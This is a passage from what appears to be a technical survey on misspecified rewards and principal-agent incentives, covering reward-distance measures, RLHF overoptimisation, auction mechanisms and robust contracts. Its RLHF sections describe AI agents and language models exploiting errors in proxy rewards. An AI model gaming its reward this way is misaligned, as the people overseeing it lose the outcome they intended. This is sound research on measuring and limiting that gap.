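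Together, the bounds make STARC essentially unique, because any other distance with both kinds of bound must stay within fixed multiples of the worst-case share lost, and so within fixed multiples of STARC. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. But the multiples may be large, and two distances that satisfy the theorem can still rank two proxies differently by closeness to the true reward.

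### EPIC and DARD

STARC builds on EPIC, an earlier distance introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). EPIC removes shaping by averaging rewards over states and actions drawn independently of each other. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised functions. In the three-action example, EPIC gives the same distances as before. With several states, the two measures can differ, because EPIC does not account for which states an action can lead to.

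This gives EPIC an advantage when the agent may face unfamiliar conditions. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent chooses correctly until A becomes unavailable, and then it chooses C, the worst option. Similarly, an agent using the proxy (1, 0, 2) takes the action with true value 0 instead of the one with true value 1 if the best action becomes unavailable.

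Gleave and colleagues prove that, whatever the environment's dynamics, the principal loses at most 16K‖R‖d/(1 − γ) when the proxy is optimised rather than the true reward. Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is larger when the sample of transitions used to calculate the distance gives poor coverage of those that the two optimal policies make. The bound can be very loose. In the three-action example with equal sampling, K is 3 and γ can be set to 0 because there is only one step. For the proxy (0, 2, 1), the bound exceeds 30, although the principal cannot lose more than 2.

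Skalse and colleagues object to using ‖R‖ as the scale, because a reward function can contain large numbers that make almost no difference to what any policy earns. The principal could then lose most of the attainable range even at a small EPIC distance. EPIC also doesn't remove redistribution, so two reward functions that rank all policies identically can be a positive distance apart, and the distance therefore gives no lower bound on the loss. Gleave and colleagues had acknowledged this, and argued that no distance could provide a lower bound for arbitrary environments, because even opposite rewards cause no regret if actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by calculating the distance separately for each environment.

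Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, identified a more practical problem with EPIC. Its averages include impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, and a learned reward function gives unreliable values for these because it was never trained on them. Their own distance, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment. Skalse and colleagues reply that DARD has no proven regret bound and that impossible transitions can still affect it. In their counterexample, the environment cycles through three states whatever the agent does, and two reward functions differ only on transitions that never occur. The DARD distance between the two functions is positive, even though all policies are equally good under either one.

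Skalse and colleagues don't consider STARC's dependence on the dynamics a meaningful limitation, because the analyst can sample transitions from the environment where the agent will work. That is reasonable for a robot in a known factory, but not if conditions may change in unforeseen ways. Ignoring the dynamics is also a problem, because they determine how serious an error is. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy equals the true reward except that it gives one-twentieth of the final goal's reward at an intermediate stage. The agent can stay there and collect this reward at every step, whereas reaching the goal commits it to a long period without reward, so it never moves on. The same error would do little harm if the agent could collect the intermediate reward only once.

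### How well the distances predict regret

In 2023, Skalse and colleagues published the main comparison of the three measures. They generated small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and calculated distance and regret for 49,152 pairs of reward functions, counting only the regret from optimal policies. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a version of STARC that measured size and distance in the same way as the other two. Using absolute instead of squared differences raised STARC's figure to 0.873, while one variant of EPIC fell to 0.052. Besides its theoretical advantages, STARC thus predicted regret moderately better than EPIC and DARD, at least in environments small enough for exact calculation.

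Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples in a larger environment, a simulated robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimate was 0.90 for a proxy equivalent to the true reward, although the correct distance was 0, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The other proxies fell in between, in the expected order. They think that sampling noise always pushes the estimate up. The analyst can still rank the proxies, as they point out, but the regret bound is of no use without a reliable value for the distance.

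Samples can also miss the states that matter most. In a maze experiment from 2020, Gleave and colleagues designed a proxy called Mirage, which was identical to the true reward except that it gave a higher reward near a false goal behind a wall. Random exploration rarely reached that area, so the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017, yet agents trained on Mirage got a true return of −30.4. A reward learned from preferences was further from the true reward, at 0.069, but agents trained on it got −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. When Gleave and colleagues added samples from an expert that could get around the wall, the distance for Mirage rose to 0.397.

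Poor coverage is common because agents cannot make most conceivable transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, of which an agent moving one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. They designed another distance, SRRD, to work with such sparse samples. They also criticise STARC for relying on state values, which can take about as much computation to obtain as training a policy. Reward distances were meant to avoid that computation.

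### The policies that training reaches

A worst-case bound covers policies that the agent may never adopt. Developers of language models, for instance, commonly maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's responses have changed from the original model's. The best policy under this rule multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1 (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*).

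Suppose the three actions are possible responses and the original model gives each equally often, so the principal gets 1 on average. If developers train it on the proxy (0, 2, 1), the principal gets 1.06 at λ = 5, 1.15 at λ = 1 and 1.01 at λ = 0.2. Training on the true reward with the same penalty would have given the principal 0.07, 0.42 and 0.99 more. The principal's regret therefore depends heavily on how hard the developers optimise, although the distance between the rewards is always 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find more generally that the gap grows as the proxy's errors increase and as the penalty weakens.

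They also show how to predict the principal's gain without training the model. The analyst samples responses from the original model and scores them with both reward functions. The expected gain is the covariance between the true reward and the factor e^(r/λ), after rescaling that factor to average 1. When the analyst has true scores, this prediction is more informative than a worst-case distance because it applies to a particular policy. But it assumes ideal optimisation, and PPO and GRPO, two widely used training algorithms, fell well short of that in their experiments.

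The speed of training also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a more accurate reward model can lead to worse results after a fixed amount of training if its scores vary too little across the responses of the model being trained. In some cases, even the true reward was a worse training signal than a proxy. Reward distances don't capture this because they concern which policies score well under the proxy, not how quickly training reaches them.

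In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained language models over four rounds, learning a new proxy in each. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges. To track the proxy's errors, they standardised the reward models so that models that ranked policies the same way counted as equal, then compared their score distributions. The proxies improved from round to round, but the language models still exploited some of the remaining errors after the fourth.

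Another approach also uses the worst case, but applies it to a single policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers every true reward within a distance δ of the proxy and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. For the earlier proxy (0, 2, 1), with δ = 2 and distance measured as the sum of absolute differences, always choosing the second action gives a maximum regret of 1. Choosing it three-quarters of the time, and the third action otherwise, reduces the maximum to 0.75. However, δ depends on the scale of the reward.

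### Objectives that leave something out

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes distances as particularly suitable for evaluation when data on the true reward are available. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such data are rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest comparing proxies with a good stand-in. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a proxy within 0.10 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward. This bound doesn't help if the stand-in omits something the principal cares about and nobody knows how far the stand-in is from the true reward.

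*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omissions of this kind. In its model, the principal values several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because until then the agent can reduce it further to increase something the proxy rewards.

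One of their examples is a content recommendation system. The principal's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose that these two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, for a utility of 16, and that no attribute can fall below 0. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, lower than before the system was used, when revenue and quality are about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are 0.

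Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a bounded set, so that gains in one attribute cannot make up for unlimited losses in another. The condition fails if, for example, the resource limit applies to the sum of the attributes and the principal cares only about that sum. Each unit taken from well-being can then add a unit to revenue, so the principal need not lose anything. Where the condition holds, the principal can still benefit by revising the proxy at regular intervals.

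STARC's upper bound limits the loss only as a share of the attainable range, so the loss itself can be unlimited. As the lowest possible level of well-being falls, the range grows, and even a small share of it can be a very large loss. The distance also cannot reveal an attribute that the analyst has overlooked, because the reward function used as the standard of comparison would omit it too. A proxy with the same omission could then be at distance 0.

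## How strongly is the agent tempted to deviate?

Whether an agent deviates depends on both its objective and its payoffs under the contract. Incentive slack directly measures the temptation to deviate as the agent's payoff from the intended action minus its payoff from the best alternative.

In the worker example, the principal intends high effort. For any bonus t above 0.125 the best alternative is low effort, so the slack is

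(0.8t − 0.25) − (0.4t − 0.05) = 0.4t − 0.20.

| Bonus t | Worker's payoff from high effort | Worker's payoff from low effort | Incentive slack | Deviation gain | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | +0.04 | 0 | 0.32 |

The deviation gain is the most the agent can gain by departing from the intended behaviour. It equals the shortfall when the slack is negative, and is zero otherwise. It is therefore zero at both t = 0.5 and t = 0.6, although only the higher bonus leaves any room for error.

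### Slack as a margin for error

Suppose the principal believes that high effort costs the worker 0.25, but the true cost is higher. At t = 0.6, the worker still chooses high effort as long as the true cost is no more than 0.29. At t = 0.5, the worker switches to low effort if the true cost is 0.27, because high effort then gives it 0.13 and low effort gives it 0.15. An error of 0.02 thus halves the principal's payoff, from 0.40 to 0.20.

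Each 0.01 of slack adds 0.025 to the bonus, which the principal pays 80% of the time, so the principal's average payment rises by 0.02. To guard against an error of 0.02, the principal would offer 0.55 and keep 0.36 on average. This is better than offering 0.5 if the principal thinks there is more than a 20% chance of such an error.

The size of error the slack allows for depends on which estimate is wrong. If high and low effort both cost more than the principal thought, by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change. At t = 0.6 the worker would keep making a high effort until the extra cost reached 0.23, at which point idling would be just as good. If the principal has instead overestimated the chance of success under high effort, the slack of 0.04 is enough to keep the worker at high effort as long as the true chance is at least about 0.73, rather than the estimated 0.8.

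### Agents with private information

Sometimes the principal needs information from its agents rather than effort. An auctioneer, for instance, wants bidders to reveal how much an item is worth to them. Economists call a rule that turns such reports into decisions and payments a mechanism, and an agent's private information its type. Agents are supposed to report their types truthfully, so the deviation gain is the most an agent can gain by misreporting. In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) call a mechanism γ-incentive compatible if no agent can gain more than γ by misreporting.

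An agent's gain from deviating depends on its type and on what it knows about the other agents' reports. An analyst can calculate the largest gain or the average, either before or after the agent learns those reports, which gives four figures for the same mechanism.

In a first-price auction, a truthful bidder always gets a payoff of zero, because it either loses or pays what the item is worth to it, so anything it could earn by misreporting is a deviation gain. Suppose there are two bidders, whose values for the item are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One has value v, and its rival bids truthfully.

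If the bidder knows the rival's bid b, and b is below v, it can bid just above b and gain v − b. The largest possible gain is 1, when v is 1 and b is 0. The average gain is 1/6, because v and b differ by 1/3 on average and v is higher half the time.

If the bidder does not know the rival's bid, a bid of x wins with probability x and earns x(v − x) on average. The best choice is x = v/2, which gains v²/4. The gain is 1/4 for a bidder with value 1, and 1/12 when averaged over all values.

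In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the other bid. A bidder's own bid therefore affects only whether the bidder wins. A truthful bid wins exactly when the price is below the bidder's value, so all four figures are zero.

| Auction | Largest gain, rival's bid known | Average gain, rival's bid known | Largest gain, rival's bid unknown | Average gain, rival's bid unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
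| First-price | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| First-price, auctioneer halves every bid | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-price | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows how much the bidder's knowledge matters. Here the auctioneer halves each bid before running a first-price auction, so the bidders don't have to. A bidder that doesn't know its rival's bid can do no better than report its true value, which makes the auction Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC). But a bidder that found out the rival's bid could gain 1/8 on average by misreporting, so the auction removes that temptation only if the bids stay secret.

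### Which figure to use

Lubin (2014), in *Games and Meta-Games*, writes that the most widely used of these measures is the most a bidder could gain by deviating if it knew the other reports. This measure is easy to understand and calculate, but it assumes that bidders know far more than they usually do, and a single rare case can determine it. Lubin prefers to assume that bidders know their own values and have only a rough idea of the others', which is the assumption behind the figure of 1/12, but this measure is harder to compute in complicated markets. A bidder that had to choose one bid before learning even its own value would bid 1/4 and gain 1/16, but Lubin thinks this assumes too little knowledge.

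The choice of measure affects which mechanism looks best. Lubin studies exchanges in which participants buy and sell bundles of goods, such as rights to radio frequencies. A theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite implies that no such exchange can always be incentive compatible, efficient, voluntary and free of subsidy. Removing every temptation would require larger discounts than the exchange can afford. A payment rule called Threshold distributes the available money to minimise the largest gain from deviating. Another, called Small, gives full discounts to participants with little profit at stake and none to those with the most. Small does badly on the worst-case measure, but Lubin reports that it often worked well in earlier tests with strategic participants. He explains that an exchange may achieve a higher total value by leaving a few participants with strong temptations.

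Researchers also measure deviation gains differently, so 0.01 in one paper may not be comparable with 0.01 in another. Balcan and colleagues, who estimate deviation gains from samples of agents' types, mainly study the measure that equals 1/4 in the first-price auction. Work on auctions designed by neural networks mostly uses the measure that equals 1/6.

All four figures assume a truthful rival. In equilibrium, both bidders in the first-price auction bid half their values. Against such a rival, a bidder that doesn't know the other bid gains 1/6 on average, and 1/2 at most, by bidding half its value instead of its full value. Both gains are twice as large as against a truthful rival. Lubin considers equilibrium reports the better standard, but notes that analysts typically assume truthful ones because finding an equilibrium can take a lot of computation.

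### Training a network to remove the temptation

When a seller has several items, it is hard to find the auction that earns the most revenue while keeping truthful bidding best for every bidder. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, trained a neural network called RegretNet to find such auctions. It is named for the bidders' regret at having told the truth, which is their deviation gain. One part of the network uses the bids to set the probability that each bidder gets each item. The other sets each bidder's payment as a fraction of its reported value for what it expects to receive, so a truthful bidder never pays more than its actual value for what it expects to receive.

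The network learns from random samples of bidders' values. For each sample, the program looks for every bidder's most profitable misreport by starting with a false report and repeatedly adjusting it in whatever direction increases the bidder's payoff. Let g be the average gain from these misreports. With one bidder, the network is trained to minimise

−revenue + λg + (ρ/2)g²,

where λ and ρ set the size of the penalty. At regular intervals, the program increases λ by ρ times the remaining gain, so a temptation becomes more expensive the longer it persists. For example, a change that adds 0.004 to revenue and 0.001 to the deviation gain is worth making while λ is below about 4, and worth undoing once λ is higher.

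In one test, a single bidder wanted two items, each worth between 0 and 1. The best incentive compatible auction earns 0.550 on average. RegretNet's auction earned 0.554, and the bidder could gain less than 0.001 by misreporting its values. Dütting and colleagues explain that RegretNet's auction could earn more than the optimum because it was not perfectly incentive compatible.

Larger violations distort revenue more. With two bidders and three items, an older method based on linear programming earned 1.53, compared with 1.291 for RegretNet. But under the older method, bidders could gain 0.019 by misreporting, and some truthful bidders paid more than their items were worth to them. These revenue figures are all calculated on the assumption that bidders tell the truth, but a positive deviation gain gives bidders a reason to misreport.

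The reported gain can also be too low, because the search may miss the most profitable misreport and make the auction look safer than it is. For the final evaluation, Dütting and colleagues therefore tried 1,000 random starting points for each search. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) points out that the initial penalties and the rate at which they grow also affect the balance between revenue and deviation gain. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), which uses RegretNet mainly as a baseline, sets an explicit tolerance of 0.0001, strengthening the penalty when the gain is above it and weakening the penalty when the gain is below. *A Survey of Online Auction Mechanism Design Using Deep Learning Approaches* (2021) describes another variant, which penalises the gain available to a bidder that does not know the other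 bidders' reports.

### Repairing a mechanism afterwards

A designer can also start with a mechanism that is nearly incentive compatible and remove the remaining temptation. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balseiro, Besbes and Castro, 2021) describes a method usually attributed to Noam Nisan. With a single buyer, the mechanism is a menu in which each type of buyer has an intended option but could gain up to ε by choosing another. The seller reduces every price by a fraction η and lets the buyer choose freely.

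The buyer may still switch to a cheaper option, but not to a much cheaper one. If the new option's original price is lower by d, switching reduces the buyer's discount by ηd. Apart from the discount, the buyer gains at most ε by switching, so d can't be more than ε/η. The seller therefore loses at most the discount plus ε/η. If ε is 0.01 and η is 0.1, the loss is at most 10% of revenue plus 0.1. Choosing η = √ε keeps the total loss roughly proportional to √ε.

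This method can reduce welfare because some buyers switch to options that suit them less well. Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* by working out which types envy which. If several types envy one another in a loop, each receives the item and price that it envied. Nobody is worse off, and the seller's revenue doesn't change when all types are equally likely. Once no loops remain, the seller lowers the price for a type that envies another, along with the prices for any types that would then envy it, until the envy disappears. The seller loses at most ε times the number of types, summed over all bidders.

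Suppose a buyer is equally likely to be any of 100 types. Type k values item k at slightly more than k/100, item k − 1 at exactly k/100, and the other items at zero. The seller charges k/100 for item k, and would earn 0.505 on average if buyers were truthful. Every type k except the first can gain almost 0.01 by claiming to be type k − 1.

To stop type 2 from doing this, the seller has to lower the price of item 2 to about 0.01, the price of item 1. It can't raise the price of item 1 instead, because type 1 would stop buying. But once the price of item 2 falls, type 3 wants to pose as type 2, so the price of item 3 must fall as well, and so on up to type 100. Every buyer ends up paying about 0.01, and the seller loses 98% of its revenue to remove a temptation of 0.01.

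Conitzer and colleagues use a version of this example to prove that no method can do much better in the worst case without reducing welfare. In their version, each type values its two items equally, but the proof needs the tiny difference. Without it, the seller could give each type the item below its own, losing no welfare and less than 0.01 in revenue.

In this example, the seller would do far better not to repair the mechanism. Nearly every buyer would claim to be the type below their own and pay 0.01 less than intended, so the seller would still earn about 0.495, and welfare would hardly change. Conitzer and colleagues measure the cost of a repair against the revenue from truthful buyers. They leave to future work how the original mechanism performs with strategic buyers, which a seller needs to know when deciding whether to repair it.

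The repair also has trouble with the average gain that RegretNet penalises, because an average of 0.01 could mean that one buyer in a thousand can gain 10. Reducing that buyer's price by 10 costs the seller only 0.01 on average, but more common types may then want to pose as the rare one, and the seller would have to reduce their prices too. Conitzer and colleagues prove that when some types are more likely than others, sometimes no repair can preserve welfare with only a negligible loss of revenue.

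### Small temptations and large losses

Deviation gain's main limitation is that it measures the agent's payoff, not the principal's. At a bonus of 0.499, the worker gains only 0.0004 by choosing low effort over high effort, but this reduces the principal's payoff by 0.20. As the bonus approaches 0.5, the worker's gain approaches zero while the principal's loss stays at about 0.20, so the ratio of loss to gain grows without limit.

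A large deviation gain can also be harmless to the principal. Suppose the worker finds a way to make a high effort that costs it 0.05 instead of 0.25 and is just as likely to succeed. It gains 0.20 by abandoning the method the principal had in mind, and the principal loses nothing.

If both bidders in the first-price auction were truthful, the seller would earn 2/3 on average. In equilibrium they bid half their values, so it earns 1/3. The seller also earns 1/3 in the second-price auction, and in both auctions the item goes to the bidder who values it most. Switching to the second-price auction would therefore eliminate the deviation gain without increasing the seller's revenue.

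The deviation gain can be zero even when the intended behaviour is not good for the principal. For example, a principal that aims for low effort and pays 0.125 has an incentive compatible contract, but it gets 0.05 less than it could by paying 0.5 for high effort.

Even when the agent is willing to help, a small tolerance can have a disproportionately large effect. Balseiro and colleagues ask how much more a seller could earn from a buyer that accepts any option within ε of its best and chooses among these in the seller's favour. For many common distributions of the buyer's value, including the uniform, the maximum gain is of order ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times as large. The seller can achieve this rate only by making it partly random whether the buyer gets the item; without randomisation, the gain is of order ε. A buyer that resolved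 near-ties against the seller could reduce the seller's revenue, by an amount that depends on the mechanism.

Some researchers argue that agents will ignore small gains because finding a profitable misreport takes effort. Conitzer and colleagues reply that an agent may find one easily, especially if it uses the same mechanism repeatedly, and can then profit from it every time. A gain of 0.001 per auction is probably not worth much thought to a one-time bidder, but it adds up to 1,000 for a firm that bids a million times.

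## What does a slightly suboptimal agent cost the principal?

At a bonus of 0.5, the worker is indifferent between high and low effort, so the smallest mistake can halve the principal's payoff. A principal who expects small mistakes can offer a contract that withstands them, but that contract costs more.

An action is a δ-best response if the agent's payoff from it is less than δ below the payoff from its best action. Bacchiocchi and colleagues let the agent take any δ-best response and judge a contract by its robust payoff, which is the principal's payoff when the agent takes the δ-best response that is worst for the principal. The best robust contract maximizes this payoff.

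This definition covers mistakes whatever their cause. The principal may have misjudged the agent's costs, or the agent may have misread the contract or failed to work out its best action. Some mistakes can be converted directly into a value of δ. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, show that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's probability for every event is within ε of the true one, the action it chooses gives it at most 2ε less than its best action would. An agent that thinks an event is 70% likely when it is really 75% likely therefore loses at most 0.10.

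### A robust contract for the worker

Let δ be 0.04. At any bonus from 0.5 to just below 0.6, low effort leaves the worker less than 0.04 worse off than high effort, so the worker might choose it. At 0.6 the slack reaches 0.04 and low effort is no longer a δ-best response. The principal then gets 0.32 for certain, compared with 0.40 from an exact worker at 0.5. If the principal settled for low effort instead, it would need a bonus of 0.225 to make idling 0.04 worse for the worker than low effort, and it would get only 0.31. The best robust bonus is therefore 0.6. The principal expects to do better with 0.6 than with 0.5 if it thinks the worker is more than 40% likely to choose low effort at 0.5.

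Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove general bounds on the best robust payoff. Let OPT be the principal's payoff under the best ordinary contract, 0.40 in the example, and let S again be the first-best, 0.55. If all rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the best robust payoff is at least OPT − 2√δ + δ and at most S − δ, or zero if S − δ is negative.

| δ | Best robust bonus | Robust payoff | Lower bound | Upper bound |
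|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.525 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.26 | −0.11 | 0.46 |

The bonus in the last row is lower because, once δ exceeds 0.05, securing high effort costs the principal more than it is worth. The principal does better with a smaller bonus that ensures at least low effort.

The upper bound holds because the agent can always opt out at no cost, leaving the principal with nothing. To guarantee a positive payoff, the principal must ensure that opting out would lower the agent's payoff by at least δ. The agent's payoff must then be at least δ, so the principal gets at most S − δ.

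### Moving payments towards the reward

The proof of the lower bound constructs a contract that achieves it. The principal starts from the best ordinary contract, under which the agent takes action a, and moves each payment a fraction √δ of the way towards the principal's reward for that outcome. *The Complexity of Contracts* used this kind of shift earlier. Let b be any δ-best response to the new contract.

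1. For every action, the change raises the agent's expected payment by √δ times what the principal would have got from that action under the old contract. Actions that were better for the principal therefore gain more.
2. Under the old contract, the agent liked a at least as much as b. Under the new one, it prefers a to b by less than δ, because b is a δ-best response.
3. The change has therefore increased the agent's preference for a over b by less than δ. By step 1, this increase is √δ times the difference between the principal's old payoffs from a and b, so that difference is less than √δ. Under the old contract, b would have given the principal more than OPT − √δ.
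4. Under the new contract, the principal keeps a fraction 1 − √δ of its old payoff from b. It therefore gets at least (1 − √δ)(OPT − √δ), and since OPT is at most 1, this is at least OPT − 2√δ + δ.

The fraction √δ balances two losses. If the principal moved the payments by a smaller fraction φ, the agent could choose a worse action, costing the principal up to δ/φ. A larger φ would give away more of the reward. The sum of δ/φ and φ is smallest when φ = √δ.

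In the worker example √δ is 0.2, so the bonus moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1, to 0.6. This happens to be the best robust bonus, and the principal gets 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. The bound guarantees only 0.04, for two reasons. First, the proof allows for an action that would have given the principal barely more than 0.20 under the old contract and still tempts the worker under the new one. Such an action would reduce the principal's payoff to about 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16. The worker doesn't have one, since low effort would have given the principal exactly 0.20, not more. Second, step 4 counts the principal's sacrifice as a fifth of 1 when it is only a fifth of 0.40, which accounts for the remaining 0.12.

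Neither kind of waste occurs if the worker can choose any chance of success between 0 and 1 at no cost. An exact worker would then need no bonus, because it resolves ties in the principal's favour, so OPT is 1. If the worker tolerates a loss of up to 0.04, a bonus of 0.2 guarantees only a chance of success of at least 0.8, because a worker that falls short by 0.2 loses 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The principal is then guaranteed 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which equals the bound. A bonus of 0.1 or 0.4 would guarantee it only 0.54. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show, for a similar problem with a finite list of costless actions, that the gap between the best robust payoff and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the list grows.

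The principal's loss depends on how far apart the worker's possible actions are. The original worker can slack off only by dropping from high effort to low, and a modest bonus prevents that. The principal then loses only 2δ, as long as δ is at most 0.05. A worker with a continuous range of options can always slack off a little more, and no affordable bonus stops it from slacking off as much as its tolerance allows. The bound is therefore most informative for jobs in which quality varies smoothly.

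In either case, the best robust payoff approaches OPT as δ approaches zero. Only a principal that keeps offering 0.5 risks the sudden drop from 0.40 to 0.20.

### Finding the best robust contract

To calculate the best robust contract when there are many possible actions, Bacchiocchi and colleagues consider every pair of actions. For each pair, they assume that one action is best for the agent and the other is the δ-best response that is worst for the principal. Every other action must then leave the agent at least δ worse off than its best action, be no worse for the principal than the assumed worst response, or both.

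With n actions, these either-or conditions could be combined in 2^n ways. But because the contract doesn't affect an action's surplus, both conditions set an upper limit on the expected payment for that action, and only the looser limit matters. Which one is looser depends on whether the action's surplus is above or below a single threshold that applies to all actions. When the actions are sorted by surplus, the threshold can fall in only n + 1 places, and each gives a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. With 20 actions, this means 8,400 linear programs instead of about 420 million.

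When an agent chooses among combinations of tasks, finding its best response can be hard. *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (2026) allows the agent's response to be up to τ short of its best, and finds that the principal's additional loss is of order τ/ε, where ε is the precision with which the principal searches for the best contract. A more precise search (a smaller ε) therefore makes the principal more vulnerable to the agent's errors.

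Both methods assume that the principal knows every action the agent can take. In Gabriel Carroll's model, which Dütting and colleagues describe, the principal knows only some of them. For a principal that has to learn by experimenting, Bacchiocchi and colleagues give an algorithm whose average shortfall per round against the best ordinary contract eventually falls to at most 2√δ. That bound is 0.02 if δ is 0.0001 but 0.4 if δ is 0.04, and a shortfall of 0.4 would be the principal's whole payoff in the worker example.

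### When the principal cannot pay

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a possibly randomized strategy, and a follower observes it and responds. The leader resembles a principal but influences the follower through its own actions instead of payments. Security agencies have used such models to plan airport patrols.

For example, an inspector announces how often it will inspect a firm, and the firm then complies or cheats. The firm gets 0.5 if it complies, 1 if it cheats and isn't inspected, and 0 if it cheats and is inspected. The inspector gets 1 minus 0.4 times the inspection rate if the firm complies, and 0 if it cheats. The firm is willing to comply once the rate reaches 0.5, so the inspector's best commitment is to inspect half the time, for a payoff of 0.80. But at that rate the firm gets the same payoff from cheating, which would leave the inspector with 0.

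Such ties are typical of optimal random commitments. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) explains that the best commitment generally lies at a corner of the region where the follower's response is optimal, and recommends moving slightly inside that region. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that in almost all Stackelberg games the best commitment is unique, and that if it is random, the follower has another best response that is worse for the leader. The leader can usually break the tie with a tiny change to its commitment, as a principal can by raising the bonus slightly, but Bulinski and colleagues point out that the leader is still exposed to any follower that accepts slightly less than its best payoff.

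*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) defines the inducibility gap, Δ, as the largest margin by which the leader can make any chosen follower action better for the follower than all the others. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is less than Δ, robustness lowers the leader's payoff by at most δ/Δ. The leader can stay within this bound by playing its ordinary commitment with probability 1 − δ/Δ and, with probability δ/Δ, the strategy that most strongly induces the response it wants. That response is then better for the follower than any other by at least δ on average.

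The inspector can make either action 0.5 better for the firm by always or never inspecting, so Δ is 0.5. For δ = 0.04, the inspector plays "always inspect" with probability 0.08 and otherwise inspects half the time, for an overall inspection rate of 0.54. The inspector's payoff is then 0.784, a loss of 0.016, which is within the bound of 0.08.

With weaker penalties, the inspector could lose its entire payoff. If a firm that cheats gets 0.45 even when inspected, constant inspection makes complying better by only 0.05, so Δ is 0.05. A firm that optimizes exactly would comply if inspected at a rate of about 0.91, leaving the inspector with 0.64. For δ = 0.04, the inspection rate has to rise to about 0.98, and the inspector gets 0.61. For δ = 0.05, the inspector has to inspect every time and gets 0.60. If δ is any larger, no inspection rate rules out cheating, and the inspector's guaranteed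 payoff drops to zero.

In contract design, the best robust payoff never jumps like this as δ changes, because the principal can always offer the agent a larger share of its reward, which strengthens the agent's preference for whatever benefits the principal. This holds generally, but the bound on the principal's loss is of order √δ. When the inducibility gap Δ is large and δ is very small, δ/Δ is a better bound. Lin and Chen show that a bound of this kind also holds for contracts if every action can be made strictly best.

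Robust commitments are also harder to compute. In a Stackelberg game, the sum of the two payoffs depends on the leader's strategy, so sorting the actions by surplus doesn't work. Gan and colleagues prove that even getting within 1/(2n) of the best robust payoff is NP-hard, where n is the number of follower actions, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. Their exact method takes time that grows like 2^n, which is manageable when the follower has only a few actions. Simpler commitments are not reliable substitutes, since in one of their games the ordinary commitment and one that prepares for every possible response both fall at least 0.25 short of the best robust payoff.

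### Agents that learn

An agent may also choose suboptimally because it is still learning how to respond. Computer scientists evaluate this learning in hindsight with two measures. Ordinary regret is what the agent would have earned by taking the best single action in every round, minus what it did earn. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action, such as replacing low effort with idling while keeping all other choices the same. An agent is a no-regret learner if its average ordinary regret per round approaches zero, and a no-swap-regret learner if its average swap regret does. Every no-swap-regret learner is also a no-regret learner, because swap regret also allows replacing every action with the same one.

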